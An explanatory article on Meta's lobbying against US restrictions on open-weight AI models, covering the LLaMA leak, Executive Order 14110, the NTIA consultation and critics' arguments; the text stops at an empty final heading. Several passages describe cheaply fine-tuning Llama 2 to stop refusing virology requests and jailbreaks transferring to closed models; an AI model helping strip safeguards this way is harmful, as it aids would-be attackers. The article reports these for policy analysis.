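# Meta's advocacy in the US federal debate over open-weight AI models

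## Open weights and how they became a federal question

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2023 the US federal government has been considering whether to restrict the release of such models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has been among the main companies arguing against restrictions, and it has a stake in the outcome because it built its Llama family of language models around open-weight release. Much of the argument concerns the fact that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

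### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model while a learning algorithm adjusts the weights towards values that produce the behaviour the developer wants. Meta trained the largest version of its first LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). Few organisations can afford training on that scale, but anyone who has the finished weights can use the model without repeating it.

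ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on closed models. OpenAI keeps the weights private, and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other software query the model. The company can see what people ask, block accounts and change the model overnight.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without going through the company that developed it. They can fine-tune it by training it further on their own data, perhaps in a language the developer neglected. They can also compress it to run on a smaller machine or merge it with another model. A hospital can run it on patient records without sending them elsewhere, and a fraudster can train it to stop refusing requests and then share the altered copy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that later studied the question, explains that all of this takes far less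 skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. It adds that people also get around the safeguards of closed models, through cleverly worded prompts or the fine-tuning services some companies offer. A company can notice this and respond, but nobody monitors a private copy.

For the same reason, a release is permanent. A developer can remove the weights from a distribution site such as Hugging Face, but anyone who has already downloaded them can share them again. The French developer Mistral AI first published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control of distribution. Legal demands have somewhat more force against very large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres, which a court or agency can find.

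A developer can also choose an option between open and closed release, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages and checking for problems at each stage. Meta limited LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, but they leaked online about a week later.

### Why "open source" is a disputed name

Meta calls its Llama releases "open source". The term comes from software, where it has a settled meaning, set out in the Open Source Definition that the nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains. Among other things, an open-source licence must let anyone use the software for any purpose.

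Llama licences restrict who can use the models and for what. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, and no one could use Llama 2 to improve a competing large language model (Fortune, 2023). Meta also attached an acceptable use policy that prohibits certain applications. The Open Source Initiative welcomed the wider access but objected to Meta calling the model open source. Its *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". About a year later, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* complained that the Llama 3 licences kept the old restrictions and added new ones, including an exclusion of people in the European Union.

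The Initiative is right under the established definition, and it is hard to see how Meta could rebut it. The 700 million clause discriminates between users, even though it affects only a handful of very large rivals. The dispute matters less for security policy than for Meta's reputation. The federal inquiry concerned weights that are "widely available", whatever the licence, and terms of use are unlikely to deter a criminal who downloads a model. The dispute matters more when politicians promise to support "open source" AI, because it is unclear whether the promise covers Llama.

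### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It granted access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence, though it described this as "publicly releasing" the model. On 3 March someone posted a torrent on the forum 4chan that let people download the model over BitTorrent, as Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

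This was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models with researchers. It also appeared to be trying to remove copies. One user's copy went offline after a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub alleging unauthorised distribution. The effort made little difference, and three months later two senators could still describe LLaMA as available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

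On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread because it had so little protection, and that the company appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk before releasing it (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They also thought LLaMA was too compliant. They wrote that it would produce a note from someone posing as a person's son in need of money, while ChatGPT would refuse.

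That comparison is a little unfair, since ChatGPT was a finished consumer product and LLaMA was a general-purpose base model for researchers. The senators' argument about what happens after a release was stronger. A company that runs a centralised model can update it after discovering abuse, but people who want to misuse a published model can keep using the version they downloaded.

In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley asked for answers to nine questions by 15 June, including whether Meta had any policy on when a model becomes too capable to publish and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead. They did not ask for a ban. They accepted that open models help outside researchers find and fix flaws, and that closed development could leave AI in the hands of a few incumbents. They also acknowledged that people had already used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing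 and fraud. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open research at a company meeting.

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2, with weights free for commercial use as well as research, and named Microsoft as its preferred partner. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It also described safety work of the kind the senators had found missing, including adversarial testing by staff and outsiders and a guide to responsible use. But Meta was now publishing the weights intentionally, whereas the first model's weights had leaked from a restricted release.

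### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It supplied the category around which the federal debate then formed, the "dual-use foundation model". A model belongs to it if it meets all of these conditions:

- its training data are broad, and its training generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels;
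- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. That rule is sensible for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards.

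In a separate provision, Biden directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing these models to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

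The model that had alarmed Blumenthal and Hawley fell far below the general threshold and would not have triggered a report. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the largest LLaMA, that gives a rough total of 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, which is well under one per cent of the threshold. The provision only required companies above the threshold to report, and did not stop them from publishing the weights afterwards.

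Biden postponed the decision on open weights themselves. Section 4.6 of the order cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks" from widely available weights, such as the removal of safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department, acting through the head of the NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations.

### The NTIA's request for comment

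The NTIA opened the consultation on 21 February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and set a deadline of 27 March. The request contained about forty questions. Some were about definitions, such as whether a model counts as widely available once 10,000 entities have it, once a million do, or only when it is openly published. Others were about forecasts, such as how long it takes for an open model to match a closed one. The agency asked how open weights affect competition, research and national security, how their risks compare with those of closed models, and what part hosting sites such as Hugging Face should play. It also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. Other questions covered whether the 10^26 figure was a useful long-term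 measure of risk and what role the government should have in "supporting or restricting" availability.

The NTIA received 332 comments, including Meta's, according to its resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

Many of the commenters wanted the NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the weights adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. For example, an open model that can write a convincing scam email adds little risk, because closed chatbots will often write one too if the request sounds innocent, and scammers had templates long before either. The open model would perhaps lower scammers' costs and leave companies with no account to suspend. But if an open model could find unknown flaws in hospital software, and every closed service blocked such requests, nearly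 all of the risk would be marginal.

The NTIA adopted this approach and also compared new models with open models already in circulation, since restricting a new model achieves little if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. Microsoft, Mozilla, Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all endorsed some form of marginal analysis in their comments. They agreed on the method but could still disagree about the result, which depends a good deal on the baseline. An analyst who compares each release only with the previous one may find a small marginal risk every time while the total risk keeps growing. The NTIA rejected the crudest version of this reasoning, writing that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

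### What the government could do

Federal policy could limit open weights in several ways short of an outright ban. Export controls could cover the weights of certain models, which would come close to banning their public release, since foreigners could download them too. Congress could require a licence to develop or release a model. The day after the letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Hawley proposed one for companies working on generative AI in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*. Mandatory testing would delay publication until a model had been evaluated, and might make it depend on the result. Liability rules could make developers pay for harm that others do with their models, a heavier burden for a company that cannot withdraw a model once the harm begins. Procurement rules could either keep open models out of government contracts or favour them, and the NTIA listed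 such rules among the means of promoting openness. Any direct restriction on publishing might also be challenged in court. Some commenters told the NTIA that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 24 February 2023: Meta announces LLaMA, for approved researchers only.
- 3 March 2023: A user posts the model on 4chan.
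- 6 June 2023: Senators Blumenthal and Hawley write to Zuckerberg.
- 18 July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2 for research and commercial use.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 21 February 2024: The NTIA asks for public comment on open weights.
- 27 March 2024: The comment period closes.
- 30 July 2024: The NTIA advises monitoring open-weight models and, for the time being, not restricting them.
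- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which encourages open-source and open-weight models.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which provides for voluntary government access to some models before release.
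- 24 July 2026: More than 20 technology companies, Meta among them, urge policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open weights, according to Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*.
- 10 August 2026: Meta releases a new open-weight model and Zuckerberg calls for lower US barriers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).
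- 21 October 2026: Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm.

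## Meta's case against restrictions

Meta's 48-page response to the NTIA's questions, filed in March 2024, is still its fullest account of why the government should not restrict open weights. Mark Zuckerberg has since added to the case. For part of 2026, Meta did not release the weights of its new flagship model.

### The 2024 filing

Meta argued that closed models are less secure than they seem. Employees or hackers can steal the weights, and a company can publish them by accident. Outsiders may also copy a model's behaviour by sending it many queries and studying the answers. Meta pointed to an arrest earlier that month over the theft of AI trade secrets from Google. The leak of Meta's own LLaMA was a more obvious example, but Meta described that release only as an early stage for researchers. Meta also argued that after a theft, only the developer of a closed model knows enough to limit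 the damage, because nobody outside the company has been able to look for the model's flaws.

Meta also expected open models to match closed ones regardless of what any one company did. It noted that Llama 2 beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many benchmarks, but this was weak evidence, since GPT-3 dated from 2020 and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year before the filing. Meta's conclusion was fairly modest: closed models are not inherently safer, and every developer should plan for criminals getting hold of its weights. That seems right, but a theft may never happen, and a thief may keep the model private, whereas publishing the weights guarantees that anyone can get them.

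Meta also argued that openness lets more people look for faults. It said that since releasing Llama 2 it had logged dozens of bugs, requests and improvements from outside developers, and had changed its next generation of models in response. It also cited BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot that researchers found they could trick into remembering misinformation. Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. In both cases the improvements went into the next model, so anyone who kept using the old one kept its flaws. Meta's comparison with software security is weaker. It credited the open-source community with finding and fixing four famous vulnerabilities, but two of them, Spectre and Meltdown, were flaws in processors, and a third, Heartbleed, had been in open-source code for about two years before anyone reported it.

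Meta wanted the government to judge open models by their marginal risk. It gave the example of phishing, which is much older than language models. A model can write more sophisticated emails, and in bulk, but an email does no damage until someone installs malicious code or types in a password. Meta concluded that the best defences work at that point. Multifactor authentication, for example, can stop an attacker who has a stolen password, whether a person or a model wrote the email. Language models are also good at detecting phishing, so restricting them would take a tool away from defenders while criminals kept their existing methods. Meta also saw no clear advantage in keeping models closed, since people can get around a closed model's safeguards.

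Meta's reasoning has a gap because it acknowledged the scale of phishing but then considered the risk one email at a time. Suppose one recipient in a thousand falls for a carefully tailored email. A gang that can write 100 of them a week will catch someone about every ten weeks, while a gang using a model to write 10,000 will catch about ten people a week. The harm grows a hundredfold even though each email is no more dangerous. A closed model might supply the same volume, so the comparison with closed models is more important here. Phishing is also a convenient example for Meta because good defences exist at later stages. Where those defences are weak, as they may be against a new pathogen, the same test could lead to the opposite conclusion.

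For similar reasons, Meta asked for rules on how AI is used rather than on the technology itself. It wanted the law to divide responsibility among the company that trains a model, the developers who adapt it, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. Under this approach, a government agency that uses a model to decide social security claims should face stricter standards of fairness and appeal, whether the model is open or closed. Meta thought binding rules on the models themselves were premature, because researchers did not yet agree on how to measure the risks and any benchmark written into law would soon be out of date. Regulating uses is sensible for a benefits office but does much less about criminals who use a model anonymously.

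Meta also objected to the executive order's compute threshold. It called compute a poor proxy for risk, because a small model fine-tuned for a dangerous task could do more harm than a huge general one. It also expected that, as costs fell, far smaller training runs would produce the same capabilities. This is a good criticism of the 10^26 figure, but it does not obviously favour less regulation, since a regulator who accepted it might decide to cover more models.

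Meta's last main argument was that if the United States restricted its own companies, developers abroad would build on models from other countries, which Meta warned might reflect the values of authoritarian governments. It named competitors from China, France and the United Arab Emirates. As a precedent, it cited the export controls on encryption in early web browsers, which it said were counterproductive and which the government largely rolled back. It also cited rules on dealing with Huawei that had discouraged American companies from helping to set 5G standards while Huawei took part. The encryption case supports Meta's claim that controls on software can backfire. It is a weaker guide to how dangerous AI models are, because encryption mostly protects people, while a general-purpose model can help an attacker as readily as a defender.

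### What Meta asked for and what it conceded

Meta asked the NTIA to recommend that the federal government "minimize" restrictions on open models, but it also asked for government action. It wanted adequate funding for the work under Biden's executive order, particularly for the US AI Safety Institute, the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was to develop ways of testing advanced models. It also wanted the institute to work faster and cooperate formally with its counterparts abroad. Meta asked for bipartisan federal legislation to set common standards so that companies would not face different rules in each state. In its trade recommendations, it asked the government to make open source a central part of US foreign policy and to protect American companies from foreign governments that discriminate against them or demand access to their models.

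Meta's concessions are unusually frank for a lobbying document. It said that a determined and well-resourced actor could overcome every technical method that it knew of for regaining control of published weights. It admitted that developers cannot patch an open model the way they patch ordinary software. It also wrote that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced", and gave examples from its own laboratories. Meta had published only a demo and a research paper for Audiobox, an audio generator, because people could use it to impersonate voices. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

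Meta conceded in its filing that opening a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", given that training the next generation could cost more than $1 billion. It asked that companies keep the power to decide how open each part of a system should be, so it was defending the developer's right to choose as much as openness. Meta has used that power freely since.

### From the 2024 letter to the 2026 joint letter

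Zuckerberg made a bolder case in an open letter in July 2024. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, quotes him calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future". He argued that it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He treated concentrated power as a danger in its own right, whereas the filing had mentioned competition mainly as an economic benefit. He also explained that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. However, he said on a podcast that year that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish.

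In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced a plan to build "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that works for each individual. He wrote that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, which it kept proprietary (*Introducing Muse Spark*). In July it started selling developers access to an updated version (Aragon Research, *Meta Monetizes AI with Muse Spark 1.1 Developer Release*), although Zuckerberg had previously said Meta did not need to earn money this way.

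Meta was in this position when it signed the joint letter of 24 July 2026. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined by then, but Anthropic had not.

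The signatories put less weight on leaks and more on customers than Meta had in 2024. They argued that a business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its data, choose its supplier and avoid paying top prices for routine tasks. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but said defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also argued that closed models pose a security risk, describing a handful of providers as single points of failure.

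Their requests also differed from Meta's earlier ones. They wanted more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions". They also asked policymakers to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and to address unlawful extraction from closed models through narrower legal measures. They did not mention a federal testing body or a national law on AI standards.

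### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg wrote an opinion piece for the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 and developed its themes at much greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. In 2024 Meta had mostly argued that open weights add little danger, but in this essay he argued that the greater danger comes from too few people having powerful AI. He said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

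To illustrate this, he said that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argued, people would use theirs to find and fix weaknesses, and systems would become safer than they are today. He expected defenders to come out ahead because they usually have more computing power, so they can get more work out of the same model. He also noted that companies handling recent security incidents, including Hugging Face, had used open models to patch vulnerabilities.

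The argument depends on defenders moving as fast as attackers, and Zuckerberg was less sure of this in biology. He called for "additional humility", proposed controls on harmful materials and faster approval of treatments, and said Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That could be too late for open weights, which Meta could not withdraw after release. The essay's main principle also does not require open weights, since a free chatbot puts AI in everyone's hands while its owner keeps the ability to withdraw it. Much of what Zuckerberg promised was access to Meta's own services.

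On policy, Meta's essay is more specific than the joint letter:

- **Distillation.** Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Unlike the joint letter's signatories, he did not set unlawful extraction apart from ordinary practice.
- **Training data.** He complained that American developers face restrictions that foreign ones do not, and asked the government to reduce them. He did not name the rules, though copyright is the likeliest candidate.
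- **Foreign models.** He opposed restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, on the grounds that it would leave them with worse AI and centralise power. He wanted American models to win by being better.
- **Chips.** He supported continued export controls on AI chips, which he thought had slowed foreign laboratories.
- **Government access.** He proposed that leading companies give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it engineers to secure critical systems.

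Meta's support for chip controls looks inconsistent with its criticism of export controls in 2024, but it is reasonable to treat chips differently from model weights because customs officers can stop a shipment but not a download. Chip controls also hurt Meta's foreign rivals, while controls on weights would hurt Meta.

Zuckerberg offered the checkpoint proposal as an alternative to a fixed government review before each release. He argued that even a two-month lead is valuable and that delaying American models by a month could let foreign ones get ahead, although he accepted that a longer wait might be safer when the lead is large. Early access would give officials time to fix vulnerable systems, but it would be a weaker check on the model itself, because a model can gain abilities late in training and he did not suggest that officials should be able to stop a release. Meta would still decide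 whether to release a model. Its independent directors were to approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release met them.

### Muse Glimmer and the promised Muse Spark weights

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on the day the essay came out. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) describes it as a small model that can run on a laptop, distilled from the larger, closed Muse Spark. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without the usual Llama restrictions. Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, "in coming weeks".

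Meta kept the promise about nine weeks later, releasing the model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. It explains that Meta gave this version extra safety training because people would run it without the protections built into Meta's own services. The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

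When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, it was no longer the company's best model. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would release that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). A few days before the Muse Spark Open release, it had introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger system that it wants to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The release still mattered for the argument about American leadership. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, though behind the best Chinese ones.

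Muse Spark Open's licence was more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Lambert lists an acceptable use policy, a duty to display "Built with Muse", and a separate agreement for companies above a revenue threshold that he puts at $20 million a month. The terms also cover the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. Attaching conditions to learning from the model is hard to reconcile with Meta's essay two months earlier, which defended the right to learn from anything one can observe.

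### The charge of self-interest

Meta's interests readily explain its advocacy. The company makes most of its money from advertising, so it loses less revenue by giving a model away than a rival that sells access would. Free models also push down the price rivals can charge and draw developers towards Meta's technology. Nolan suggests that Meta also returned to openness in 2026 because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it needed to reassure investors, and openness gave it a political argument for government support. The releases fit this account. Meta opened its models when it was trying to catch up, closed Muse Spark when it hoped to compete at the top, and now opens models that are a step behind its best.

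The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that Meta's motives do not determine whether its arguments are true. Whether weights leak is a question of fact, and researchers can measure how much an open model adds to a criminal's abilities, whatever Meta's interests are. Organisations with different interests have also endorsed much of the case. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation do not have an advertising business like Meta's to protect, and OpenAI and Google signed the joint letter even though they sell access to closed models. If self-interest disqualified Meta's arguments, it would also disqualify those of any closed-model seller that asked the government to restrict free competitors. Meta also told the NTIA openly in 2024 that business needs would affect what it released.

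This reply is convincing for the filing's general arguments, which outsiders can test. It is less convincing for the policies Zuckerberg requested in 2026, such as looser rules on training data and no fixed review before release. Both would help Meta directly, and the case against a fixed review depends partly on trusting the company's own safety tests. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, it said the model had met its thresholds for release and that the full evaluation report would follow.

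## The case for restrictions and the NTIA's answer

Meta conceded in its filing that nobody can reliably take a model back after publishing it. People who favour limits on open weights conclude from this that a developer should have to be much surer of a model before releasing it, and perhaps should not make the decision alone. The NTIA heard both sides in 2024 and advised against restrictions for the time being, but told the government to prepare for them.

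### The argument for limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI, thought existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe. But it wanted to set a precedent that developers publish weights only when they are confident that no significant harm will follow. It doubted that anyone could have that confidence about a powerful model. Testers can find only the abilities they know how to draw out, and people keep getting more from finished models through better prompts, supporting software and further training. If they discover a new danger that way after the weights are public, it is too late to withdraw the model.

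Removing safeguards is also cheap. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes how MIT researchers spent about $200 on computing to stop the largest Llama 2 model from refusing virology requests, even from users who said they were planning an attack. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may not help for long either. The developers of Evo, an open model that designs DNA and proteins, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but within a month someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of one such group of viruses.

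Open models can also help people attack closed ones. The NTIA gave an example from Seger and colleagues' 2023 paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, in which a method for getting around Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

OpenAI (2024) gave the best example of what monitoring can do. It said that it and Microsoft had caught several state-linked hacking groups using its models and disrupted their operations, which would have been impossible if the groups had run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, and the NTIA noted that the example also counts against restricting open models, since these hackers had used closed models when open ones were available.

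The last part of the argument is about rival states. Americans and their adversaries can all download the same model, and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that adversaries may gain more. The United States had the better models in 2024, so other countries had more to learn from them, and a Chinese laboratory that could not buy enough chips to train a model could download one instead. Withers also argued that Meta's comparison with open-source software is weak. Publishing ordinary code helps people find the flaws that put its users at risk, but with a powerful model the risk may come from the user, and nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code.

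### Bans, tests and thresholds

Few of these critics want a ban on open weights. MIRI comes fairly close for future models. It thinks the government should stop releases that are not in the public interest, and it doubts that current tests can show a powerful model to be safe. It still supported more openness for the models of 2024, which outside researchers need for safety work. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wants a limit based on what a model can do. He told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). According to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development, open or closed.

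Others proposed narrower measures. Johns Hopkins asked the government to consider whether export controls might one day be justified for models that could help someone start a pandemic. Withers suggested encouraging the spread of American models that are level with China's or slightly ahead, and discouraging the spread of the most advanced models. OpenAI wanted developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to assess them for catastrophic risk before any release, and to test open models with the kinds of changes criminals might make. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, suggested changing product liability law to encourage testing and certification of open models.

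Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a similar position in July 2026 after his company declined to sign the industry's joint letter. He said he had never advocated a ban and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, open or closed, and to let the results show whether open models are riskier (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Although this testing would cover both kinds of model, it would probably weigh more heavily on open ones. A tester can take a closed model's monitoring and filters into account, but a careful tester has to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results. That may well be the right outcome, though it would also suit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

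### What the NTIA concluded

In its July 2024 report, the NTIA applied the marginal-risk test strictly. It compared open models with closed ones, existing technology and open models already in circulation, and it excluded any risk that AI models outside the dual-use category posed equally. This ruled out some of the clearest evidence of harm, since people were already using open image models to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. The NTIA accepted that closed services can block this more easily. But the models involved were far smaller than the "tens of billions of parameters" in Biden's definition, so restricting dual-use foundation models would not have affected them.

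The NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with weapons than the internet already did. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, because a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear. Criminals may have used Llama 2 to help steal login details, but they also had plenty of free hacking tools. The NTIA thought open models might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception in the near term, whereas Meta's filing had used phishing as an example of low marginal risk.

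The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions "at this time" but did not rule them out in the future. It argued that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to determine whether restrictions were appropriate. It recommended that the government take three steps instead.

1. **Collect evidence.** Agencies would fund research, encourage audits and disclosure, and compel them where appropriate. They would also decide which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights.
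2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would set warning signs and thresholds for each risk, and would track how long open models take to match closed ones. The NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway".
3. **Act if the risks clearly outweigh the benefits.** The options included banning the release of some models' weights, requiring a licence before release, giving access only to selected users, and making hosting sites remove restricted models. The government could also act elsewhere, for example by controlling the materials for a weapon.

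The NTIA illustrated the process with a grid for weapons risks. One side lists who could build a weapon with a model's help, from an average person to someone with a specialised doctorate, and the other lists how hard the materials are to get. If a model enables someone with a master's degree to build a weapon from unregulated supplies, the government should consider restricting the models or the materials. If the builder needs a doctorate and heavily regulated supplies, the government doesn't need to do anything.

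The NTIA admitted a weakness in this plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the report offered "relatively little insight" into future ones, and proof of a serious danger might come only after the release that caused it. The NTIA hoped to use closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later. But it said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

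### How far the NTIA agreed with Meta

The NTIA advised against restrictions, which was the immediate decision Meta wanted. It judged open models by their marginal risk and agreed with Meta that measures aimed at how people use a model are often better than measures aimed at its weights. It also shared Meta's doubts about size thresholds, noting that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

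Meta and the NTIA differed more over what should happen next. Meta considered binding rules on models premature, while the NTIA was willing to consider compulsory audits, licences and bans if the evidence changed. Meta had also told the agency that nobody could give a general estimate of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, but the NTIA recommended measuring that lag.

Several groups without Meta's commercial stake had asked for much the same approach. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) urged a focus on marginal risk, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. CDT and Mozilla also drafted a joint letter on the benefits of openness, which the Open Source Initiative signed. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, came closer to Meta's full position. It opposed restrictions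 on open models, drew the same lesson from the history of encryption, and wanted American officials to defend open models abroad. Given this support, the NTIA could easily have reached its conclusion without Meta's filing.

### How far open models are behind

The NTIA's plan depends heavily on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the leading closed models. In 2024, MIRI put the lag at about two years, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. More recent estimates are much lower. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong.

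| Source | Abilities compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

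These figures come from different tests, so the table does not show a trend. The gap between public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on questions their developers could have seen in advance. If so, the longer estimates may be more accurate. AISI used its own tests throughout and did find that the cyber lag was shrinking from its range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

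Even the longest of these estimates leaves the government little time. The NTIA had about nine months to consult the public and write one report. If an agency working at that pace started when a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model, it would probably still be drafting when an open model caught up.

### Whether open weights add serious risk

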